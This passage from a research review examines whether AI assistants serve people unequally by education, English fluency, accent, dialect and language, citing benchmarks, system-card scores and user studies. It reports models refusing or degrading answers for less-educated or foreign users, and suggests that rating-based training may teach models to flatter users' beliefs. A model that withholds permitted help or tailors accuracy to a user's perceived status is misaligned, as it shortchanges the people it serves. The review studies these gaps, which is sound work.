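Claude's score fell by 2.4 points when the American user was described as less educated, and by 25.5 points when the Iranian user was. Refusals count as failures in these scores and probably explain part of the larger drop. GPT-4's scores showed no effect of education here, although with a different set of less-educated biographies they fell by two to three points on SciQ, which was significant.

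Llama 3 scored at least 11 points lower with each of these four biographies than with none, and it scored lower for the more educated American than for the less educated one. It had scored slightly above the control on SciQ with the doctoral students' biographies, so something in these four other than schooling probably lowered its scores. Comparing the less-educated users only with the control would therefore mean attributing the whole drop to their schooling. Comparing two biographies is fairer, and it gives strong evidence against Claude but only patchy evidence against the other two models.

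Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people don't usually introduce themselves this way. Someone like Alexei, for example, probably wouldn't mention folk music when asking about a bar graph. Language models wrote most of the biographies and tend to caricature the people they describe, which may have exaggerated the results.

### What newer models do

In *MIRA*, the closest test of 2026 models, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models 60 low-risk health questions. They wrote each question in the style of someone who knows medical terms and again in the style of someone who doesn't, instead of adding biographies. They also varied the language (English or Chinese), formality and framing, for a total of 4,320 prompts.

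The models almost never refused or deflected a question, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in the 230 answers they checked. But all five models left out more information, including mechanisms, warning signs and next steps, when the question suggested that the user knew little about health. In formal English, the less expert wording raised scores for oversimplification by between 0.08 and 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

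This effect is small. The worst model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.79 points worse than the best, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user's choice of model mattered at least five times as much as the style of the question. The expert versions also gave clearer context, and a clearer question should get a fuller answer from a doctor too. Xu and colleagues count only missing content as a fault, so their measure does not penalize a model for explaining things simply.

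So 2026 models answered people whom Claude 3 Opus might have refused, but the two studies differ too much to serve as a before-and-after comparison. Xu and colleagues excluded risky subjects, while Claude 3 had refused users from Iran and Russia mostly on subjects such as weapons, drugs and reproductive anatomy. Xu and colleagues also didn't mention anyone's schooling or nationality. Showing that the old problem is gone would require testing new models with the old biographies and questions.

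### How well the request is written

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) measures how much a user's fluency in English matters, using a dataset called FABLE. The researchers took real requests that people had made to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each into English several times, at different levels of fluency. One of the least fluent versions begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate." This produced 190,911 variants, and the researchers gave a random 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

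They scored each request from 1 to 4 on content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics, which covers spelling and punctuation. Another model then scored the answers from 1 to 5. An extra point on one of the fluency scales went with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better. (The analysis dropped organization because it overlapped too much with the other scales.)

These small effects add up. The estimates imply that a request scoring 1 instead of 4 on all four remaining scales would get an answer 0.8 to 1.4 points worse. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues found that making a model ten times larger improved answers by about 0.21 points. Few people write that badly on every scale, but someone who scored one point lower on each would lose at least as much as they'd gain from the larger model.

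The models generally didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but requests that were less developed, less organized or plainer in vocabulary got answers with the same weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues don't test why. Chat models learn to write correct, standard English whatever they receive, which would explain the lack of copied mistakes. That doesn't make up for a request that lacks detail or is poorly organized. If someone asks for a letter to a landlord without explaining what happened, the model has less to arrange into an argument and fewer specific words to work with.

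Spelling mistakes still made answers worse. Mechanics, which includes spelling, and content were the two scales most strongly associated with better answers, perhaps because both affect how easily a model understands what the user wants. So a person with poor spelling may get a less useful answer, even if the answer itself has no spelling mistakes.

The estimates are rough for several reasons. A model generated all the variants from Chinese requests, and people with other first languages make different mistakes. Human checkers rated the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some lost information. The grader was given a fluent version of each request, which kept bad English from biasing its scores, but it may also have marked models down for missing details they never received. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). In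 comparisons between requests with similar meaning, answers were still better when the content, vocabulary and mechanics were better, but slightly worse when the grammar was better. Those comparisons and the finding about copied organization and vocabulary each cover only three models.

The study also covers only the first reply. A user who gets a weak draft can ask for a better one, although Zhou and colleagues rightly point out that the extra work is itself a disadvantage. The study used writing tasks, such as summaries, personal messages and fiction, so its results are weaker evidence about legal or medical advice.

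### Typos and tone in medical advice

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether wording affects medical advice. They took patients' questions from a Reddit forum and a set of cancer cases, and removed those in which the patient's sex mattered medically. Then they changed each message in nine ways, such as adding typos or extra spaces, swapping the patient's gender, or making the tone anxious or more dramatic ("colorful"). They prompted GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model to assess whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a test or other resource.

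All nine changes altered the models' advice about managing at home, by roughly 7 to 9 percentage points on average. Colorful language had the largest effect, at 12.9 points, compared with 7.0 for typos and 6.4 for extra spaces. These figures count changes in either direction. Colorful language made the models significantly more likely to recommend managing at home, but typos did not. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men, a difference that is hard to explain medically.

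Doctors might also react to tone, so the models should be compared with them. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when only gender or style changed. A larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave messages to five models and ten physicians, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the tone became colorful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points.

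The rewriting may have changed the medical facts as well as the tone, so the researchers looked only at cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points of accuracy on average across the changes of gender and tone, and two smaller models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, lost 13 and 14. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 1.3, though it started from the lowest accuracy. The physicians' average changed by less than a point, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the majority recommendation didn't change.

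Changed wording led models to recommend less care in the 2025 study, but often led them to recommend more unnecessary care in the 2026 study. Even with the original wording, the models in the 2026 study recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. The two studies tested different models, so both findings may be correct. A patient who writes dramatically can tell from these results that the advice is less reliable, but not whether to expect too little care or too much. All the models in both studies were old by late 2026, and newer ones have yet to be tested for the same weakness.

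### Being helped and being scored

Much of the research on accent and dialect examines how a model judges a person, not how well it helps that person. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study of AI that scores interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even though everyone read the same script. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes a study in which ten open-weight models judged would-be tenants, neighbors and roommates from sentences with the same meaning in four varieties of English. The researchers found that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

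In these cases the user is the employer or the landlord, and the person being judged may never see the software. An unfair score may do more harm than a poor answer from an assistant, since it can keep someone from getting a job or a home. But it is not direct evidence against the claim that an assistant helps everyone equally well. A model could rate a Nigerian speaker unfairly in an interview and still explain a tenancy agreement to her clearly.

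Developers offer voice interfaces partly to reach people who struggle with text. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) played eight audio models matched recordings of men and women saying the same words. They asked each model to describe the speaker by choosing between terms such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant." With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of choosing the profession stereotyped as male were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When the model read the same words with a name attached, the odds were about 1.3 times as high for a man's name as for a woman's.

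Three of the eight models showed no significant bias, and models that were better at recognizing a speaker's gender tended to be more biased. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by the same researchers, a third said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them. But voice could deter some of the people it is meant to attract, because 43% of those who had never used a chatbot were strongly concerned that a voice system might infer their gender or ethnicity, compared with 8% of daily users.

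That experiment still asked models to label a speaker, which few people do when they want advice. Some tests come closer to measuring help. *VIBE* (2026) found that accent changed models' output most when they gave advice and least when they reviewed a candidate. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the Washington study, and it suggests that a test of scoring is a poor guide to how a model will treat its users. But *VIBE* measured how much the output changed, not whether it got worse, and one of its two sets of recordings had only 24 speakers.

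*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the quality of advice across six English accents. One model, LFM2-Audio, was 0.59 points less helpful to Eastern European speakers than to speakers of southern British English. For Qwen3-Omni, the strongest of the three models tested, the largest gap between accents was 0.14 points. The models were almost equally polite to everyone, so rudeness would not have alerted speakers who got worse advice. When an AI judge ranked the answers against each other, the differences between accents were too small to be statistically reliable.

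On exam questions, accent seems to matter even less. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models and found them fairly robust to speakers' demographic traits, but sensitive to the language and the order of the answer options. An accent helped in one test in *MMA-ASIA* (2025), where a Qwen model was 3.6% more accurate on questions about Japan when a synthetic voice asked them with a Japanese accent instead of a standard English one, presumably because the accent was a clue to the subject.

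None of these studies shows whether people with different accents or dialects solve their problems equally well. Finding out would require recruiting speakers and giving them a task to complete.

### Why the gaps arise

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models pick up prejudice from their training data. Psychologists have found that native English speakers tend to consider non-native speakers less intelligent and less competent, and people with such attitudes wrote much of the text that models learn from. This explanation is plausible, and research on dialect provides some evidence for it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ten families of open models whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. Before any chat training, one model's replies reproduced about 17% of the difference between British and American spelling in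 users' requests, but only 2% of the difference between African American and Standard English grammar. The model's preference for higher-status English therefore predates its training as an assistant.

Human ratings are another possible cause. Developers train assistants on people's judgments of which answers are better, and raters who don't know a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that a model could learn from this to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Consistent with this, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were significantly less accurate for less-educated users on the TruthfulQA questions designed to exploit models' weaknesses, but not on the others. However, the researchers didn't examine the ratings, and confirming people's beliefs doesn't explain why Claude refused to answer these users.

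Kabbara suggested to MIT News that models may refuse because training encourages them to withhold information from people they might misinform. One of Claude's refusals fits this explanation, since it included the words "would not want to guess and possibly mislead you," but the reason given in a refusal isn't reliable evidence of the actual cause.

Kou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about what training on preferences does, but they measured the style of replies rather than their accuracy. After this training, the models replied in Standard English to nearly everyone, but in all ten model families the training had still favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. This result comes from a test the researchers chose after registering their plans. The test they had originally planned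 pointed the same way in nine families, but the result was statistically clear in only two. Dialect appeared in under 1% of prompts in the two preference datasets they checked. The same stage-by-stage comparison of accuracy would be a much better test of whether ratings cause worse answers.

A third explanation is that models mirror their users. Zhou and colleagues have good evidence that better organized requests get better organized answers, and Claude's imitation of Alexei was a crude form of mirroring. But Kou and colleagues report that models had mostly stopped copying dialect by the end of training, so any mirroring is selective. Some of what looks like mirroring may also be the effect of an unclear request. An assistant that imitates weak writing needs different training, whereas one that lacks information could ask a question before answering.

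Memory features, which let an assistant use stored facts about a user in later conversations, could make these gaps more common without being their original cause. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say their artificial biographies are relevant partly because ChatGPT's memory may supply the same kind of information without the user repeating it, but they didn't test memory itself. In Weeber and colleagues' tests, real earlier conversations made a difference less often than stated identities did, so biographies may overstate the effect of memory. A developer could check this by asking the same questions from accounts that differ only in what the assistant remembers.

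## Tests in languages other than English

Language is easier to test than schooling or dialect because the language of the question identifies the user's group, so the tester doesn't have to invent a user. Scores in languages other than English have risen a lot since 2024, but most published scores come from multiple-choice exams. Results are less encouraging on tests of practical advice.

### How the tests are built

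Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones. MMMLU is the MMLU exam translated by professionals into 14 other languages. Global MMLU, from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, covers 42 languages including English. The questions are the same in every language, so testers can compare the scores directly. But MMLU includes questions on American history and law, so a high score in Yoruba partly reflects an ability to answer questions about the United States in Yoruba, and doesn't show that the model knows practical things about Nigeria, such as how to register a birth there.

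Multiple choice also makes gaps look smaller than they are. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, the percentage of answers it really knows is

(score − 25) ÷ 0.75.

A score of 92.9% in English then means that the model answers 90.5% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 76.7% in Igbo, another major Nigerian language, means that it answers 68.9% without guessing. Correcting for guessing widens the gap between the two languages from 16.2 points to 21.6. The model only has to read Igbo to pick an option, but a patient also needs it to write clear Igbo.

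Some tests start from local knowledge instead. Anthropic used two of them in June 2026. It describes INCLUDE as questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages, and MILU as a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. These tests are closer to what people need to know where they live, but their questions may be harder in one language than in another. All five models that Anthropic tested on MILU earlier that year scored higher in Hindi than in English. Easier Hindi questions are a likelier explanation than all five models being better at Hindi.

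Open-ended tests resemble real use most closely because the model has to write a full answer. Those answers then need grading, and AI graders are less reliable in some languages. Translated tests can also miss topics that matter where the language is spoken. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in parts of the West, so a health test translated from English may omit it.

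### Scores by language

In a system card, a developer describes a model, its tests and its limits. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) was the company's first to report the gap between English and low-resource languages. The table gives the percentage of Global MMLU questions each model answered correctly. Anthropic ran all the tests itself, including those of its competitors' models.

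| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| 15 high-resource languages | 91.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 92.5 |
| 12 low-resource languages | 81.3 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Swahili | 84.3 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
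| Yoruba | 73.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Igbo | 77.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 88.1 |
| All 42 languages | 87.9 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 91.8 |

Sonnet 4.6 scores about two points lower in languages such as French or Japanese than in English, and nine points lower on average in low-resource languages. In Igbo, its worst language, it makes more than three times as many mistakes as in English. The other lowest-scoring languages, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali, are also African.

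Gaps this large were avoidable even in February, since Gemini 3 Pro scored only 8.2 points lower in its worst language than in English. Gemini reasoned at greater length, typically using 1,078 tokens (chunks of text, usually a little shorter than a word) per question on a sample of English questions, compared with 246 for Sonnet 4.6. But GPT-5.2 Pro used only 127 and still had smaller gaps than any of the Claude models.

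Users may get worse results than these. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.6 at its highest effort setting, which raised its overall score by about seven points compared with no extended reasoning. Anthropic also excluded a small fraction of replies that its software could not read. If unreadable replies were more common in Igbo than in English, the true gap is slightly larger.

Scores changed unevenly across languages from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. The Yoruba score rose 7.1 points and the overall average rose 0.8, but the Igbo score fell 1.2. On MMMLU, which covers fewer low-resource languages, the average fell from 89.5% to 89.3%. The newer model can therefore look better or worse in languages other than English, depending on which languages the tester averages.

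Over a longer period, the improvement is clear. Anthropic told developers in 2025 that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 64.9% of its English score in Yoruba, 85.9% in Bengali and 89.3% in Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, reached 76.4%, 94.4% and 95.8%. Spanish started at 96.9% and barely changed. Swahili rose from 83.9% to 89.2% with Sonnet 3.7, then fell to 87.1% with Sonnet 4.

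Sonnet 4.6's Yoruba score on Global MMLU is about 86% of its English score. Global MMLU uses a different translation of the exam, but Sonnet 4.5's Yoruba score relative to English was nearly the same on both translations (79.7% and 78.6%), so the comparison is probably fair. If it is, the shortfall in Yoruba fell from 35% to 14% in sixteen months.

The gap with English is smaller for Indian languages. On MILU, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3 points below its English score in these languages, and 4.7 points below in Malayalam, its worst. It improved on Sonnet 4.5 in every language.

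The February card also compares how often the models refuse harmless requests in seven languages. Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.94% in Hindi and 0.21% in English. The Hindi rate is more than four times as high, but both are below 1%. The seven languages do not include the low-resource ones with the worst exam scores.

### How an average can hide a language

Anthropic's later system cards report higher scores in less detail. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 averaged 93.2% on Global MMLU, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU and 93.0% on MILU. It omits INCLUDE, where Mythos 5 had its lowest score, and gives no scores for individual languages.

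An average of 94% over 42 languages can include one language at 70% if the other 41 average 94.6%, or one at 53% if they average 95%. Each additional tenth of a point in the average of the other 41 offsets a drop of 4.1 points in the last one. The overall average also counts every language equally, regardless of how many people speak it, so it doesn't show how many users a low score would affect.

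A score that low in any one language is unlikely, since even Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.7% in Igbo, its worst language. But the Igbo score fell from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 while the average rose, so a higher average doesn't guarantee that every language improved. Anthropic needs all 42 language scores to calculate the average, so it could publish them in one table.

Small changes in the averages also mean little. Mythos 5 scored 93.2% in June, and the September card lists Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, at 93.6%. Each figure comes from a single run. Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 by the same 0.4 points, which could be noise. The cheaper Sonnet 5 scored 89.0%, hardly more than Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that recent gains have gone mostly to people who use the strongest models.

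### Advice on everyday questions

In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) tested models on tasks closer to ordinary use. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, basing them on real conversations with chatbots. A language model translated the requests into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Five open-weight models answered each request ten times in each language, and another model graded the answers out of five.

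All five models did best in English. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Jain and Chopra checked whether the grader was biased against Hindi by having some English answers translated into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher. This was a sensible check, but it covered only one of the three low-scoring languages.

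The differences are highly statistically significant, but ten answers to one question are less informative than answers to ten different questions, so the study is better evidence about these 20 requests than about advice in general. The models were also small or medium-sized. The larger of two Aya models had smaller gaps than the smaller one, so the best commercial models may well do better. Training matters as well as size. Magistral and Sarvam-m came from the same base model, but Sarvam-m, which its developer adapted for India, was better in Hindi.

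The language of a request also affected the cultural context of the advice. The requests contained no cultural references, but when Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English, a model could usually use that context to identify the language the user had written in. This may often help, since someone who asks in Hindi about starting a business is probably in India, but it could mislead a Hindi speaker in Chicago. The researchers also gave one model, Qwen3-14B, factual questions about different countries, and its accuracy on a given country depended on the language of the question.

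### Voting advice in English and Spanish

Judging by the exams, Spanish speakers should have little to worry about. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested how six assistants answer questions about American elections. In June 2026 the researchers asked each assistant 20 questions for each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary questions about how to vote, and the other five contained false or misleading claims.

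On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Outdated or wrong answers made up 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones. Most of the remaining gap came from answers that were correct but omitted something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. De la Fuente and colleagues put an answer in this category if a voter who followed it could be turned away or have their ballot rejected. The Spanish answers were as long as the English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

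Every assistant did worse in Spanish than in English. Accuracy fell from 89% to 82% for GPT-5.5, from 64% to 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 61% to 38% for Meta's Muse Spark. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the second most accurate in English at 84%, dropped by more than 20 points. On the simplest question, whether people can vote by mail in a given state, 42% of the Spanish answers were good enough, 35 points lower than in English.

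With 900 answers in each language, the 95% confidence interval for the overall gap runs from about 12 to 20 points, if the answers are independent. The interval is much wider for a single assistant, with only 150 answers in each language. For GPT-5.5, it runs from 0 to 15 points. The researchers asked each question once, and they chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where mistakes are more likely. They also reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces rather than the apps voters use, whose answers may differ.

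The gap nearly disappeared on questions that contained false claims. The assistants rejected those claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. This may be because journalists and fact-checkers have written more about election fraud than about the rules for correcting a signature in Arizona.

Part of the problem may be that the assistants search the web less often when people write in Spanish. When answers to the ordinary questions cited no source, only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model probably hadn't looked anything up in these cases. They report how often answers lacked citations only for the questions with false claims, where it was about 3% in English and one in six in Spanish.

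### Health questions in Indian languages

For many people in India, health advice in English is of little use, and translated exam questions don't resemble what they would ask. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) therefore asked five Indian civil-society organizations that work on health what people want to know. They then paid 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write questions from their own experience and grade three models' answers. They called the resulting evaluation Samiksha.

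The questions involve stigma, family pressure, myths and a shortage of local services, all of which an exam leaves out. Human graders judged whether the answers were clear, helpful, complete and accurate. AI graders scored the same answers within a narrower range and noticed fewer omissions and small factual differences. An evaluation that relied only on AI graders could understate a gap between languages.

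Samiksha's graders are not typical of the people equal-access claims are about. All 15 used chatbots regularly, and 14 had an undergraduate or graduate education. They can judge whether an answer makes sense in Kannada better than a foreign researcher can, but they may miss a medical error that a doctor would catch.

*UPDESH* (2025), a project to produce training data for Indian languages, used the same method on a larger scale. It made nearly 92,000 comparisons between pairs of models, using 4,399 questions in 11 languages about health, education, money and law, such as family disputes and faulty products. These comparisons can show which model gives the better answer in Odia, but not whether that answer is as good as the one an English speaker would get.

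*Inspect India Evals* (2026) tested five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, small enough that a charity on a tight budget might use them. The models did well on several safety tasks but worse on multilingual reasoning and knowledge of Indian culture. Anthropic's scores of around 93% on MILU don't show how well models this small would perform.

### Languages with few tests or none

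India's larger languages have several tests, which is unusual. People speak about 7,000 languages, and Global MMLU covers 42 of them. Bhatia and colleagues describe a mapping by Microsoft Research in which many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Few existing tests cover a particular use, such as advice on reproductive health in Tagalog. AI companies pledged in New Delhi to test in more languages, but they need suitable tests to do so.

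A high score on a single test doesn't show whether a model knows a language or only how to answer the kind of question on that test. For example, Hamna and colleagues point out that AfriMed-QA, a medical test built for African settings, uses only multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so it can't show whether an assistant gives a worried parent advice that the parent can follow.

### Whether the gaps are closing

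The gaps between languages should close as models improve in general, and the exam results support this. Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.5 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 in low-resource languages, while its English score stayed about the same. The gaps on MILU are also small, so the progress isn't limited to translations of an American exam.

A more sceptical reading is that the gaps are closing mainly on existing tests. Anthropic warns that models may have seen public exam questions during training. Having seen the questions in English can't fully explain the improvement in Yoruba, because a model has to understand Yoruba quite well to recognize them in translation. But the translated questions are also public, and a developer that wants to improve its weakest languages will work on the languages it can test.

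Sonnet 4.6 provides the most direct comparison. On Global MMLU, which is multiple choice, it scored 1.9 points lower on average in high-resource languages, including Spanish, than in English. On questions about voting, which required written answers, it scored 14 points lower in Spanish than in English. The two tests used different settings, and the voting test had so few answers that the gap could be as small as 3 points or as large as 25. Even so, a model can evidently choose the right option almost as well in Spanish as in English and still leave more out of its written answers in Spanish.

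De la Fuente and colleagues argue that this gap won't close by itself, because the models have the relevant knowledge but omit it from their answers. Their results partly support this, since Gemini was far more accurate than Grok in English, but its score fell by twice as many points in Spanish. If missing web searches are the main cause, however, developers could close much of the gap quickly.

On balance, the gap in understanding exam questions is closing, at least for the strongest models and the languages that developers test. The evidence on advice comes from single studies of different models, so it can't show a trend. Asking the next generation of assistants the same voting questions, with an updated answer key, would be a simple way to look for one.

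## What happens when real people use assistants

Tests with prepared questions leave out much of what people do with an assistant. A person has to decide what to mention, notice when the assistant has misunderstood, and choose which parts of an answer to act on. Any of these steps can go wrong more often for some groups than others, even if the model answers the same message equally well for everyone. Studies of real users capture these differences, but the main ones so far used models from 2024 or earlier.

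### Shopping help and dialect

The online shopping study by Seshadri and colleagues tested an agent, which is an assistant that can act on the user's behalf. This one could change orders in a shop's database. Each participant got four written tasks from a pool of 18, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with different switches. The agent succeeded only if it made exactly the right changes and gave the customer all the information the task required. A program checked both, so no grader could react to a customer's dialect.

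The agent ran on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers chose because it was released before the tasks were, so the tasks could not have been in its training data. That is a good reason, but the model was two and a half years old by late 2026, and the study tested no other agent.

The American participants were White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The smallest group, with 22 people, was speakers of African American English aged 55 and over; the others had about 40 each. These are the percentages of tasks in which the agent succeeded:

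| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 | 18.7 |
| All | 50.6 | 39.4 | 11.2 |

The overall gap was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Speakers of Standard American English had about 1.8 times the adjusted odds of success.

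Whether the gap grows with age is less certain. The gap is 10.5 points wider among people aged 55 and over than in the youngest age group, give or take about 17 points. The older group includes 22 speakers of African American English, who account for about 88 conversations. If those conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in the older group runs from about 6 to 31 points.

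The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of tasks for Indians, 43.7% for Nigerians and 43.5% for Kenyans. But the groups were small, so the interval for the gap between Kenyans and young speakers of Standard American English is wide, from about −5 to 17 percentage points. All the participants described themselves as at least proficient in English, so the study can't show how people with weaker English would fare.

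The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American English, against 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. It gave wrong or incomplete information about equally often to both groups. The problem therefore seems to be in establishing what the customer wanted, but the researchers didn't determine whether the user or the agent was at fault for each dialect. Of the 45 failed conversations with real people that they read, they blamed the user alone for 62% and the agent alone for about 24%. Some participants may have misread their instructions.

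Nobody in the study did the tasks without the agent, for example by filling in a form on the shop's website. The study therefore measures the performance gap between the groups but does not show how much the agent helped either one, if at all.

### Why simulated users hid the gap

Developers usually test agents like this one by having another language model play the customer. Seshadri and colleagues chose their 18 tasks so that the agent succeeded half the time, on average, with GPT-4o as the customer. That rate was almost the same as the rate with real speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points higher than the rate with speakers of African American English. A developer who relied on the simulation would have had a single score that didn't show the gap between the two groups.

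Even the agreement with Standard American English speakers is partly a coincidence, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the average. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with real Americans. When the researchers counted errors in both directions, the simulation was off by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English.

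Simulated customers behave differently from real ones. They used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, twice as often as real people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. The researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of failures in simulation, double its share with real people, which suggests that simulated customers also followed their instructions more precisely. A developer studying the simulated failures would probably work on how the agent carries out requests and give too little attention to how people make them.

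Making the simulated customers more varied did not reliably help. Giving them a typical name and a home city made the simulation 7.9 points more accurate for Indians but 8.6 points less accurate for Kenyans. The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

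### Deciding whether to see a doctor

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used a control group to measure whether using an assistant helped. They asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in medical scenarios ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

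Working alone and given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time.

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing an action, so on average the chatbots had no detectable benefit for the decision that mattered most. The control group was significantly better at naming a condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means its success rate was at most just under half.

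Users often gave the models incomplete information, and often left relevant conditions the models had mentioned out of their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, far less often than when they saw the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important details in their first message, and only seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. Users then named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users did little to filter out the wrong ones, since only 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were right.

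Small differences in wording could also lead to dangerous advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated patients were again a poor guide. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and neither their results for each scenario nor results on exam questions predicted how real people did. OpenAI's 99% figures for emergency advice also come from written scenarios, so they are closer to Bean and colleagues' results for models alone than to those for people using models.

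The main results do not compare subgroups. Bean and colleagues made the sample resemble the UK population and asked participants about their education, fluency in English and experience with AI. They report a breakdown by sex and tests of the other traits in the supplementary material, but draw no conclusions from them about who benefits. The trial was also small for comparing subgroups. If half the 600 responses for each model came from less-educated people, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in benefit between them and the other participants only if it was at least about 16 points.

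Zhou and colleagues found in the tests described earlier that less developed requests get worse answers, and Bean and colleagues found that many people leave out symptoms. People who find it harder to describe a problem may therefore get worse answers from a chatbot. But they may also do worse with a search engine, in which case the chatbot could still help them more than it helps others.

The models were old, and Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, though perhaps without helping real users more. The control group also had a good free alternative in the health service's website, and the same chatbots might be more useful in a country without such a site.

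Both studies recruited mainly through an online panel, which excludes many of the people equal-access claims are about. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) instead recruited people face to face on a campus in Bangalore whose staff included drivers, cleaners and security guards. It divided each of two groups of 100 into people with a university degree and people who had not studied beyond school. This is a good way to reach less-educated users, but with about 50 people per education group, the study could detect only very large differences, of roughly 27 points or more. Participants also responded to written cases, so the study could not follow anyone's recovery.

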